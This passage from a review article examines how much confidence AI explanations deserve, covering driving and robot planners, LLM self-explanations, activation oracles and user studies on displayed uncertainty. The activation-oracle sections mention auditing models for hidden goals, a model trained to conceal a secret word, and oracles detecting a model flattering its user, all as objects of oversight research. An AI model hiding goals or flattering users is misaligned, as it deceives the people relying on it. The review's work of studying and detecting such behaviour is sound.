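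The published paper includes further studies in which people predicted what the car would do. According to The Rundown, one involved nine experts from Motional and 30 people without expert knowledge. Another analysed data from 99 participants and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. This is a better baseline than a generic message, because speed and steering can also help people predict a car's next move. The concept explanations improved predictions in both the expected and the surprising situations that the researchers tested. Centrum.cz's *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu* reports that the benefit was greatest where the car's behaviour contradicted people's first intuition.

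Prediction is closer to an operator's task than agreement with a belief, because an operator who anticipates a mistake has more time to prevent it. But in the study with 99 participants, a person was driving the car in the recordings from public roads, so the driver's actions, not the planner's, determined what the car observed next. The participants also only watched recordings, so the study could not measure whether they would have taken over in time. It is still unknown whether CW-Net reduces crashes.

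The researchers call CW-Net a proof of concept and have tested it in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner. They report that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and warn that a commercial display must not distract drivers. In the cyclist tests, the driver could watch the same low percentage over several runs and gradually reduce the starting speed. A driver who meets a cyclist once, in traffic, may have only a few seconds to notice the number and work out what it means.

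## Confidence in the reasons that language models give

CW-Net can report only the concepts its engineers chose in advance, whereas a software agent built on a language model can put any reason into words. If such an agent controlled the delivery robot, it might write "I stopped because a van is blocking the pavement and there is no room to pass". BayesLIME can put an interval around an importance of 0.40, but not around a sentence like this, because it contains no number.

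Some researchers therefore ask the model how sure it is of its explanation. This takes one extra question and works with any model, but it relies on the model having access to its own uncertainty and being able to express it. Others measure confidence by comparing several generated explanations or by examining the probabilities the model assigns to its words. These methods need more computing time, and some need access to the model's internal workings. Nearly all the tests so far use one-off questions, not agents that act in a closed loop.

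### The first proposals

Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, tried both approaches on maths word problems and common-sense questions. They asked models to list the most important words in the question and to write out their reasoning in steps, known as a chain of thought. When they also asked for a confidence figure, the average was 94.46% and most figures were close to 100%, so the figures were too uniform to help an operator pick out doubtful explanations.

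To measure confidence from outside, Tanneru and colleagues checked whether the explanation stayed the same under probing. In one version, they put each question to the model in ten different wordings. In the other, they repeated the same question five times at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. For word lists, they counted how many of the top three words kept their rank. For reasoning steps, they used a separate language model to check whether each step in one explanation had an equivalent in the other:

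agreement = steps with an equivalent / all steps in both explanations

Suppose the robot's agent gives three reasons for stopping in one run and two in another. If two of the first run's reasons match the two in the second, four of the five reasons have an equivalent in the other run, so the agreement is 4/5, or 0.8.

Tanneru and colleagues report that more consistent explanations tend to be more faithful. To test the faithfulness of reasoning steps, they cut the reasoning off after each step and asked the model for its answer, a method called early answering. If the model already gives its final answer after the first step, it may have written the later steps only to justify that answer. This test gives one figure per dataset, so the comparison with consistency rests on five points, and the relationship was positive for four of them. The comparison cannot show whether measuring consistency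 would identify a single unfaithful explanation.

They also report that correct answers come with more consistent explanations than incorrect ones, but their statistical tests offer only limited support for this. Only 4 of 20 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, all with InstructGPT and none with GPT-3.5.

### Comparing explanations as graphs

Two explanations can use similar sentences but connect them differently. *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations* (Da, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore turns each explanation into a graph. The model lists the sub-questions it needs to answer, answers each one, and then connects the answers in the order they depend on each other. For the robot, the sub-question "What is ahead?" might lead to "a van", and "Is there room to pass?" might lead from "a van" to "no".

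The researchers repeat this several times and measure the distance between two graphs by how much editing would turn one into the other. A language model estimates how similar two answers are in meaning, and replacing one with the other adds 1 minus that similarity to the distance. If "a van" and "a parked truck" have a similarity of 0.9, the replacement adds 0.1. If "a van" and "a low battery" have a similarity of 0.3, it adds 0.7. Deleting a step adds little if it resembles other steps in the same graph, and more if it is unique. When different sets of edits would work, the distance is the smallest total.

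The uncertainty score is the variance of these distances, which is an odd choice. The following example compares three explanations at a time:

| Explanations | Distances between pairs | Average distance | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two the same, one different | 0, 5, 5 | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| All different | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |

By this score, an agent that gives a completely different reason every time is as certain as one that always gives the same reason. Counting each graph's zero distance to itself would raise the variance in the last row to 5.6, but it would also raise the variance in the row above to 6.2. Using the average distance instead would put the three cases in the right order.

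Da and colleagues compared their score with faithfulness, which they also measured by early answering. A good uncertainty score should correlate negatively with faithfulness. Across two datasets and five models, their score had the strongest negative correlation in only 6 of the 10 combinations, although they write that their method consistently outperforms the others. The best result was −0.43, for Llama-3.3-70B on maths problems, so the score accounts for about 18% of the variation in faithfulness there. For Phi4, the correlations were slightly positive. All the correlations were calculated across groups of 20 questions, so they do not show how well the score works for a single explanation.

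The graphs can also identify redundant steps, which lie on no path from the question to the answer. For example, an explanation of what causes the seasons is not needed to work out which season it is in Canada when it is summer in Australia. A display could leave out such steps so that an operator has less to read. But the model draws the graph itself when asked, and a step that is redundant in the graph may still have influenced the answer.

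### What a guarantee for explanations covers

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Li and Huai, 2025) adapts conformal prediction to give explanations a mathematical guarantee. Conformal prediction methods use past cases with known answers to set a threshold that keeps the average error on new cases below a chosen limit. Each explanation in the paper is a set of words from the question, not a sentence. The model gives each word an importance score between 0 and 1, and the explanation includes every word that scores at least 1 − λ, so a larger λ includes more words.

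To choose λ, the method needs a set of questions in which people have marked the words they consider essential. The loss for a question is the share of marked words that the explanation misses. If people marked four words and the explanation contains three of them, the loss is 0.25. For n such questions and a chosen limit α, the method takes the smallest λ for which

average loss ≤ α − (1 − α)/n

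With α = 0.45 and 100 questions, the average loss must be at most 0.4445. This limit is slightly below α in case the explanation for the new question misses every marked word.

Li and Huai's method guarantees that the expected loss on a new question is at most α. With α = 0.45, explanations will contain at least 55% of the marked words on average. Li and Huai tested the method on medical questions with α set to 0.45 and 0.8, and the higher value guarantees only 20%. Because the guarantee applies to the average and not to each explanation, it would hold at α = 0.45 even if half the explanations contained every marked word and the other half contained a tenth of them.

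The guarantee also puts no limit on irrelevant words, since an explanation that repeats the whole question has a loss of zero. In practice, the explanations were short, averaging about three words for one model at the 0.45 limit. The guarantee also doesn't depend on the quality of the importance scores, which Li and Huai present as a strength. But it would therefore hold even if the scores had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Explanations are judged against the words that people marked, so the guarantee concerns plausibility, not faithfulness.

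The proof assumes that the new question and the earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Typing errors can violate this assumption, and Li and Huai provide a second version that allows a limited number of words to be replaced by synonyms. A robot would violate the assumption in a way that the second version does not cover, because each of its actions affects which situations it has to explain next.

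### Activation oracles and the secret-word test

All the methods so far use text that the model writes about itself. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes while processing text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An operator could ask an oracle what the robot's agent was concerned about when it stopped, and compare the answer with the agent's own message.

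The oracle receives the other model's activations in place of words. Let h be an activation from the model under study, and r the oracle's own activation at the position of a placeholder in its prompt. The oracle continues its calculation with

r + ‖r‖ × h/‖h‖

where ‖r‖ is the length of r. The added part has the direction of h but the length of r, which keeps it within the range that the oracle can process. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. The tasks included answering questions about a model's instructions, classifying text and predicting the words before or after a passage.

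An oracle answers in sentences, so its answers have the same problem as the agent's own explanations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports that the answers are often too vague to disprove, and that oracles give confident but made-up answers when pushed to be specific. An oracle can also seem to succeed by reconstructing the text near the activations without detecting anything deeper.

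The most thorough study of confidence in such answers is *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, May 2026). It uses a game from the earlier work on oracles. Researchers train a model to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. They then send this model a message such as "Hint me", pass its activations to the oracle and ask the oracle for the word.

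The game has an exact answer, so nobody has to judge whether the oracle is right. Because the secret word never appears in the text, an oracle that only reconstructs the text will answer incorrectly. Without the activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 secret words, so it could be right at most one time in 20.

Torrielli and colleagues combined 20 secret words with 100 messages to the model and 3 questions to the oracle. This gave 6,000 samples for each confidence method on each of four oracles. The oracles were Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters.

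### Five ways to estimate an oracle's confidence

The study compares these methods:

- **Written number.** After the oracle answers, the researchers ask how confident it is on a scale from 0 to 100.
- **Label scoring.** They ask the same question but offer five labels from "very low" to "very high". They ignore which label the oracle would choose and calculate the probability it gives to each one. The confidence is the probability of "very high".
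- **Word probability.** The confidence is the probability of the answer word itself. Language models process words in pieces called tokens, so if a word consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the confidence is 0.4.
- **Agreement.** The oracle answers the question 20 times with some randomness. The most common word is the answer, and its share of the 20 is the confidence.
- **Candidate scoring.** The researchers give the oracle each of the 20 possible words as the answer and calculate its probability. They then rescale the 20 probabilities to add up to 1. The word with the highest result is the answer, and that result is the confidence.

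The methods differ clearly in AUROC, which shows how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones:

| AUROC | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Label scoring | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Word probability | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Agreement | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Candidate scoring | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

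The calibration errors show where a figure can also be read as a probability:

| ECE | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Label scoring | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Word probability | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Agreement | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Candidate scoring | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The confidence that the oracles wrote down did not help to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time but was right in only 22% of cases, which explains its expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.78. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher numbers on average to its wrong answers than to its right ones. In one example with the secret word "blue", it wrote 100% after both a correct answer and an incorrect one, while the agreement method gave them 75% and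 10% respectively.

Label scoring uses the same oracle and almost the same question, and it gets a useful signal. If the oracle had to write one label, it would nearly always write "very high", because that label is nearly always the most likely. But the probability of "very high" might be 0.9 after one answer and 0.6 after another, and this difference is informative. Torrielli and colleagues suggest that chat models have learned to sound confident, which hides the signal when they write freely.

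Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found a similar pattern with yes-or-no questions. When they asked an oracle whether a model was flattering its user, the oracle tended to answer "No" regardless of the activations, and its accuracy was 50%. The difference between the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No" still gave an AUROC of 0.83.

These results count strongly against asking an oracle for a numerical confidence, but nobody had trained these oracles to state their confidence. Torrielli and colleagues treat such training as a separate option that could complement their methods. All four oracles also came from the same training recipe, so the ranking might change with a different recipe.

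### Why a list of candidates helps

Candidate scoring improves the answers as well as the confidence. It was 53% to 65% accurate, compared with 22% to 43% when the oracle wrote freely. When the researchers kept only the more confident half of its answers, at least 90% were correct for every oracle.

The reason is that a secret word has to compete with everything else the oracle could write. In an invented example, the oracle gives these probabilities:

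| Word | Probability when writing freely | After candidate scoring |
|---|---|---|
| "secret" | 60% | Not on the list |
| "password" | 25% | Not on the list |
| "moon" | 6% | 75% |
| The 19 other candidates together | 2% | 25% |
| Anything else | 7% | Not on the list |

An oracle that writes freely answers "secret", copied from the question. Twenty samples would contain "moon" about once, and "secret" would be the most common answer, with about 60% agreement. Candidate scoring removes the words that can't be right, and "moon" gets 6/8 of the remaining probability.

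The data support this account. The oracle had extracted more information from the activations than its sentences showed. At least 98% of the wrong answers in free text contained none of the 20 candidates. In the same cases, candidate scoring found the secret word between 32% and 48% of the time. Even where none of the 20 samples contained the secret word, candidate scoring found it about a quarter of the time.

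The study tested only lists that contained the right answer. A list of possible reasons for a robot's stop might include "vehicle ahead", "cyclist" and "low battery" but not "bumper sensor". If the bumper sensor caused the stop, the rescaled probabilities of the listed reasons would still add up to 100%, and one of these wrong reasons could reach 75%. An operator could add "none of these" to the list, but that option would need testing.

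### What to do without candidates or labels

An auditor who examines a model for hidden goals usually has neither a list of possible answers nor examples with known answers. Torrielli and colleagues recommend measuring confidence in this case by agreement over 20 samples at a temperature of 1.0. This method's worst ECE across the four oracles was 0.18, lower than the worst of any other free-text method. They add that the order of the answers matters more here than exact calibration, because the auditor can check the most confident answers by hand first. Word probability gives a similar order from one answer instead of 20.

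Bauer and colleagues used agreement as a filter in their own version of the secret-word test. Without a filter, 46.6% of the answers were correct. When they kept only answers on which at least 8 of 10 samples agreed, 94.3% were correct, but just 19.4% of the answers remained. Out of 1,000 answers, the filter would discard 283 of the 466 correct ones. Such a filter suits an auditor looking for a few reliable leads, but an operator who needs a reason for every stop would usually not get one.

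A few examples with known answers improve the agreement method by helping to choose the temperature. A higher temperature makes the samples more varied and so lowers the agreement. On Gemma-2-9B, the ECE fell from 0.61 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.18 at 1.0 and 0.05 at 1.5. The researchers choose the temperature at which the average agreement matches the accuracy on the known examples. Five secret words were enough to bring the ECE near its best value.

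With more examples, engineers can rescale any confidence figure to match the observed accuracy. After rescaling, even the written number on Qwen3-8B had an ECE of about 0.01, but it still could not separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The delivery robot's ten figures had the same limitation when they became a constant 0.6. The improvement also depended on the examples, and when the researchers fitted the rescaling on ten secret words and tested it on the other ten, the ECE of the written number was about 0.22. Some words were much harder than others. With the agreement method, Qwen3-8B found "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12%.

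The results for an auditor without any information are probably somewhat optimistic. For three of the four oracles, the researchers chose which layer of the network to take activations from by comparing accuracy, which requires known answers. On Qwen3.6-27B, moving from the layer halfway through the network to the one three-quarters of the way through raised the oracle's accuracy from 6% to 41%. The methods for free text also used the list of candidates. If the oracle wrote a whole sentence, the researchers took the first of the 20 secret words in it as the answer, which an auditor without the list could not do.

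### Whether the wording of reasoning matches internal confidence

A language model can also express doubt in words, such as "probably" or "wait, let me check". Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, often do this, and people may take such passages as evidence of careful thought. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording of each step matches the model's internal confidence, using seven models and questions in mathematics, science, law and other subjects.

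Another language model scored how decisive each step sounds, from 0 to 1. The match for a step is

1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

If the robot's agent writes "the van is clearly blocking the way" with a decisiveness of 0.9 and an internal confidence of 0.6, the match between the two is 0.7. This match measures how well the wording reflects the model's doubt, but not faithfulness in the sense of whether the step caused the answer.

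Internal confidence has no agreed definition, so Gani and colleagues estimated it in three ways. The first uses token probabilities. The second also uses the model's activations, and takes a weighted average of each step's confidence and a running value from earlier steps. With equal weights, a step with a confidence of 0.9 that follows a running value of 0.4 gets 0.65. The third keeps the reasoning up to a given step, generates ten continuations and counts how many are consistent with the original step.

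Most average matches were between 0.64 and 0.79 for the two main models, but a high match can arise without any connection between wording and confidence. If every step has a decisiveness of 0.8 and the internal confidence varies between 0.7 and 0.9, the match is always at least 0.9, even though the wording doesn't indicate which steps are doubtful. The rank correlation between wording and confidence is more informative. For individual steps, it was 0.45 with token probabilities, 0.21 with the method that carries doubt forward and 0.16 with repeated continuations. An operator who looked for hesitant wording would therefore miss many of the uncertain steps, and how many depends on which estimate of confidence is right.

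Training a model to reason can make this worse. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary chat models with versions that other researchers had trained on long chains of thought. These are the results for graduate-level questions:

| Model | Decisiveness | Confidence from token probabilities | Confidence with doubt carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat version | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
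| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning version | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat version | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning version | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

The reasoning versions of the models sound far more hesitant, but their internal confidence hardly fell, and for Llama it rose. The hesitation seems mostly a style learned from training examples. Instructions to express doubt accurately had almost no effect on how well the models' wording matched their internal confidence on average.

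Output length may also skew the estimates of internal confidence. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026), whose method maps a model's uncertainty about its answers token by token, cites evidence that output length is strongly associated with uncertainty estimates. The reasoning versions wrote about nine or ten times as much on these questions as the chat versions, so length could account for part of the difference between them.

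### When repeated agreement is wrong

Using agreement between samples to measure confidence assumes that a model makes different mistakes each time. If the robot's agent has learned that robots usually stop for vehicles, it may write "vehicle ahead" in all 20 samples even when a low battery caused the stop, which would give 100% agreement on a false explanation.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such stable errors in answers to factual questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors may therefore make up a growing share of mistakes as models improve.

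A method based on agreement between samples can't detect self-consistent errors, where the samples all give the same wrong answer. That answer gets the highest possible confidence, so no correct answer can score higher. Across four models and two datasets, the AUROC of such a method was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, and between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent ones. Asking the model to judge its own answer and using the probability of "True" as the confidence worked somewhat better on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.75.

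In the secret-word test, agreement separated right from wrong answers reasonably well on all four oracles, so it can still be useful when stable errors occur. However, the sampling method can create false agreement. Torrielli and colleagues tried a procedure that strongly favours the most probable answers. At its most extreme setting, ten separate runs usually ended on the same word whether it was right or wrong, and the AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.67.

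A second model partly solves this problem, because different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. On questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained a detector on the activations of both the model that answered and a second model that read the answer. For Llama3.1-8B on science questions, this raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87.

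This remedy is less suited to explanations. A second model may have learned the correct answer to a science question from its own training data. But whether the robot stopped because of a van or because of its battery depends on what happened inside the robot, and a second model that reads only "vehicle ahead" has no information about that. If a van is visible in the camera image, the second model would probably accept the false explanation.

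## The view that operators should be shown less, or something else

Most of these methods give the operator more to read, such as an interval, a percentage or a label. Some researchers doubt that this helps, even when the information is accurate. An operator who supervises several robots has to read it, work out what it refers to and decide whether it changes anything, which leaves less time for watching the robots. Two operators may also understand "80% confident" differently. A hedge such as "this is probably the reason" may lower operators' trust in a true reason as much as in a false one.

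Extra information can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a test in which participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. When they then saw the AI's explanation, their accuracy did not improve further, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81.

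Operators also rarely notice when a confidence figure is wrong. In an experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants shown inflated figures recognised them as too high. The group shown inflated figures had a misuse rate of 41%, compared with 28% for the group shown well-calibrated ones.

### Complete or confident reasons for underwater vehicles

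The operator of an underwater vehicle usually cannot see it and may have to ask why it is diving or surfacing. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explain Yourself*, describe MIRIAM, a chat interface that answers such questions and attaches a confidence level to each reason. They asked an expert to watch recordings of missions and explain the vehicle's behaviour aloud, then turned the explanations into a decision tree. To answer a question, MIRIAM compares the tree with the vehicle's status and history and calculates a probability for each possible reason. A probability above 80% counts as high confidence, 40% to 80% as medium and anything lower as low.

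In one example, an operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. MIRIAM gives two reasons with medium confidence: the vehicle is getting a GPS fix, or it is moving to its safe depth of 5 metres. When the operator asks again later in the mission, more information is available, and MIRIAM gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence.

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues describe a trade-off between completeness (giving every possible reason) and soundness (giving only those with very high confidence). A display limited to high-confidence reasons would have left the operator's first question unanswered. In the invented record of the delivery robot's ten stops, the same rule would cut the false reasons shown from four to one, but also hide two of the six true ones.

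Users told the researchers informally that words such as "likely" may reduce confidence in the system, and so may not suit critical, high-risk situations. This is only weak support for the objection to hedging, because the researchers had not yet run a user study and do not report whether such words affected trust in true and false reasons equally. MIRIAM's reasons also come from an expert's interpretation of the vehicle's behaviour, not from the vehicle's software, so even "high confidence" does not establish that the software acted for the stated reason.

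### Explanations that depend on uncertain inputs

Uncertain sensor readings can also make an explanation uncertain. In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) studied this problem in feature attributions and used a one-off prediction task to test whether people benefit from seeing the uncertainty.

In their version of LIME, an input's attribution is its coefficient w multiplied by its value x. If the reading has an error of ±ε, the attribution becomes w(x ± ε). Suppose a sensor measures an obstacle as 2 metres from the robot, with an error of ±0.4 metres, and the coefficient for distance is −0.5. The attribution is then −1.0 ± 0.2. With a coefficient of −2, the same sensor error would produce an uncertainty of ±0.8. For a real model, the researchers draw many possible readings from the error distribution and calculate the attribution for each. BayesLIME treats the reading as exact,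 so its interval does not include this uncertainty.

One option is to display the resulting range, which Wang and colleagues call Show. Their alternative, Suppress, makes the explanation depend less on uncertain inputs. It adds this penalty to the sum that LIME minimises:

λ × [(σ₁w₁)² + (σ₂w₂)² + …]

Here σ₁ is the standard deviation of the first input's error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty shrinks the coefficients of uncertain inputs and shifts some of their credit to other inputs.

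Suppose the robot's camera and laser scanner both have a reading of 1, and each contributes 1 to a "stop" score of 2. The camera's error has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the laser scanner's 0.1. If the surrogate has to keep the total at 2 and otherwise only minimises the penalty, it divides that total in proportion to 1/σ², so the camera's attribution falls to 0.4 and the laser scanner's rises to 1.6. But the robot's controller still relies on both sensors equally.

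Wang and colleagues also tried applying the penalty while training the model itself. The model then relies less on uncertain inputs, but engineers need access to the training process. The two versions produced similar explanations, so an operator could not tell from the display whether the model had changed or only its explanation.

In simulations with data on 1,599 red wines, suppression was most likely to make an explanation more faithful where the original explanation was poor. The researchers measured this by the average of

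[f(x) − g(x + ε)]²

This measure compares the surrogate's output for a noisy reading with the model's output for the original one, so it scores a surrogate higher for ignoring noise, even if the model would react to it.

### The wine experiment

Wang and colleagues compared the displays by asking people to act as quality inspectors who accept a wine if they think its score is above 50 out of 100. A system predicted the score from five chemical readings, two of them uncertain. Everyone saw the uncertainty of the readings and of the predicted score. One of the five displays gave no explanation. The other four were a plain attribution, Show, Suppress, and a combination that suppressed uncertain attributions and displayed the uncertainty that remained. Many people in a pilot study had trouble reading graphs of the uncertainty, so the researchers used ± figures.

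Each participant judged 15 wines with each of two displays. The analysis included 131 people, who rated their trust and the system's helpfulness on a scale from −3 to 3:

| Result | Plain | Show | Suppress | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions out of 15 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 13.9 | 13.6 |
| Trust in the system | 1.35 | No significant change | 1.92 | 1.87 |
| Helpfulness | 1.86 | No significant change | 2.26 | 2.30 |

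Participants took longer in the Show condition than with the plain explanation (18.3 seconds per wine compared with 15.3) and made slightly fewer correct decisions, though that drop was not significant. In the Suppress condition, their decisions were significantly better than with the plain explanation, and they did not take significantly longer.

The experiment is weaker evidence for suppression than these figures suggest, because the system's prediction was on the correct side of 50 for every wine. Anyone who copied the system would have made 15 correct decisions, so a display could raise participants' scores just by making them follow the system more. The experiment could not show whether they would also have followed wrong predictions. Wang and colleagues expect that suppressed explanations would lead to misplaced trust when predictions are wrong, and leave the question for later work.

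Suppression also made the uncertainty look smaller than it was. Participants gave an error range for their own estimate of each score. With the plain explanation, this range was on average 21% wider than the system's original range, but with Suppress it was 3% narrower. Both conditions used the same prediction model, so its real uncertainty had not fallen.

In separate interviews with 12 people, the researchers found that participants used the same kind of ± figure in different ways. One thought the uncertainty of the attributions made the score even less certain, although it was only a breakdown of the uncertainty already shown. Another considered the worst case and became more confident about rejecting the wine. A third disagreed with the attribution for vinegar taint, which was −0.1 ± 1.0, and used the range to justify raising the score by a full point.

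Personality may also matter. In an exploratory analysis of the experiment, when using Show, people with a high tolerance for uncertainty gave estimates that were on average 2.1 points from the system's score, compared with 3.6 for less tolerant people. Operators who see the same display could therefore disagree about whether to accept a robot's reason.

### What people think "confidence" means

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found similar variety among chatbot users. They studied factuality indicators, which are labels, percentages or sources that help people judge whether an answer is true. Some of the eight users they interviewed took a confidence percentage to mean the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence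 meant the chatbot had already checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

An operator who reads "vehicle ahead, 85%" as a probability may still check the camera feed, while one who thinks the robot has already verified the vehicle may not. Interviewees wanted to know how the system had calculated the figure, and one suggested highlighting the less certain parts of an answer instead of giving a single figure for the whole answer.

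The researchers also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. For health questions, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident. But asking for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked an answer. They more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources.

In the experiment, 5,151 people each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer was correct or incorrect, and came with one of five indicators or none. Four of the indicators expressed high or low confidence, and each level appeared with both correct and incorrect answers.

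Among participants who saw a confidence indicator, high confidence raised the average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale. The average ratings were also 3.62 for incorrect answers and 3.77 for correct ones. The arbitrary indicator therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, although both effects were small.

The researchers then revealed whether the answer was correct. After that, the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, but correctness had a very large one. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust fell by an average of 1.4 points if the answer was wrong and rose by 0.5 if it was right. Trust also fell more overall after high-confidence indicators than after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that cautious confidence figures may be preferable.

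Sceptics can argue that uncertainty indicators matter little once people know the answer, but a robot's operator may soon learn whether the robot was right to stop and never learn whether the stated reason caused the stop. A misleading uncertainty figure for an explanation could therefore influence the operator for much longer than a misleading figure for an answer. Participants in this experiment also rated only one screenshot and did not have to act on it, so the small effects may not carry over to operators who make repeated decisions.

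### Performance on similar cases

Another option is to replace the confidence figure with a track record. A display might show that a robot handled 18 of 20 similar situations correctly, which an operator can understand without knowing how the robot calculates confidence. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested this idea with 272 people, who judged whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. They compared five displays:

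- the individual's details without any help from an AI
- the details and the AI's prediction
- the same, after an introduction stating that the AI was 80% accurate overall
- the prediction with the AI's confidence in it
- the prediction with the AI's accuracy for similar individuals and its overall accuracy

To find similar individuals, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict whether the AI would be right. The tree sorts people into groups by their characteristics. If the AI had been right about 70 of the 100 people in a group, the display would show 70% for the next person in it. Only 66% of the tree's predictions were correct.

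Behzad and colleagues report that any information about the AI's performance improved decisions. The AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar cases both helped participants judge when to follow it, with accuracy on similar cases helping slightly more. However, *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a later article by several of the same researchers, reports that the overall accuracy figure did not improve decisions. Both publications report that accuracy on similar cases helped, and the later one adds that it was especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong.

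This last result is surprising because the researchers chose cases in which the AI's confidence and its track record (its accuracy on similar cases) were always on the same side of 80%. When the AI was confident but wrong, its track record was therefore also above 80%. The track record may have helped because it was less extreme than the confidence figure.

Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right. They made better decisions but didn't report understanding the AI better. According to the 2026 article, this suggests that people learn when to trust a system through experience.

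### Displayed ranges over a week of use

A single session cannot show whether people get used to a display. Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, therefore gave 51 drivers for ride and delivery apps a tool that recommended working hours and estimated their earnings. The drivers could use it on seven days over two weeks, and 33 completed all seven. One group saw only an average for the week, and another saw an average for each day. The other two groups saw a range from a pessimistic to an optimistic estimate, and one of these also saw hedged wording that presented the estimate as what an average driver would earn.

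Before using the tool, drivers who saw a plain range trusted it more than those who saw a weekly average (4.18 against 3.34 on a five-point scale). Trust was 3.37 among drivers who saw the range with hedged wording. By the end, the four groups no longer differed significantly. Drivers generally trusted the tool more on days when they felt they had earned at least as much as it had estimated.

Although drivers shown the hedged range reported the lowest trust during the week, they were significantly more likely to keep relying on the tool than those shown a weekly average. An operator might likewise keep using a robot's explanations despite trusting them less. But Chen and colleagues counted drivers as no longer relying on the tool if they missed the next day's survey, so the measure partly reflects who stayed in the study. It also does not show whether drivers relied on the tool when its advice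 was good.

These results are tentative because each group had only about 13 drivers. In interviews, three of the four drivers who had seen ranges said they focused partly on the optimistic estimate. One of them lost trust in the tool because the pessimistic estimate seemed too low. A range can therefore lead people to plan around the optimistic end, even when the tool also shows the pessimistic end and the average.

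### What the operator may miss

The main reply to the sceptics is that suppression can hide a fact the operator needs. Suppose mud on the robot's camera makes its readings uncertain. A suppressed explanation would attribute the next stop mainly to the laser scanner, so the operator would have less reason to clean the camera. The robot would still rely on the camera, because suppression changes only the explanation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that suppression may mislead people about how much an input matters. They recommend showing the original explanation with its uncertainty, and the suppressed version as a supplement.

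Withholding less certain reasons has a similar drawback. If MIRIAM had not answered the operator's first question, the operator would not have known that the vehicle might be heading for its safe depth. To limit the extra reading, a display could show that no reason has reached high confidence and list the possible reasons only on request.

Most of the evidence for showing less also concerns the uncertainty of an answer, a prediction or future earnings, rather than of an explanation. This includes the studies of miscalibrated confidence, factuality indicators, similar cases and gig drivers. They show how people react to displayed uncertainty in general, but an operator may react differently to uncertainty about an explanation. Only the wine study and the work on underwater vehicles deal with uncertain explanations, and only the underwater vehicles operate in a closed loop. Experiments on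 supervising robots test reliance more directly.

A track record requires similar past cases. A robot with a 70% chance of handling a situation correctly would succeed in all of its first three attempts about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34), and the display would then show 100%. Unusual situations, where the operator is most likely to need help, have the shortest records. Operators can also keep a record short by taking over. If they always do so on icy pavement, the robot never builds up a record on ice, and a display that counts all pavements as similar would show its performance on dry ones instead.

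## Whether a confidence figure for an explanation can be checked

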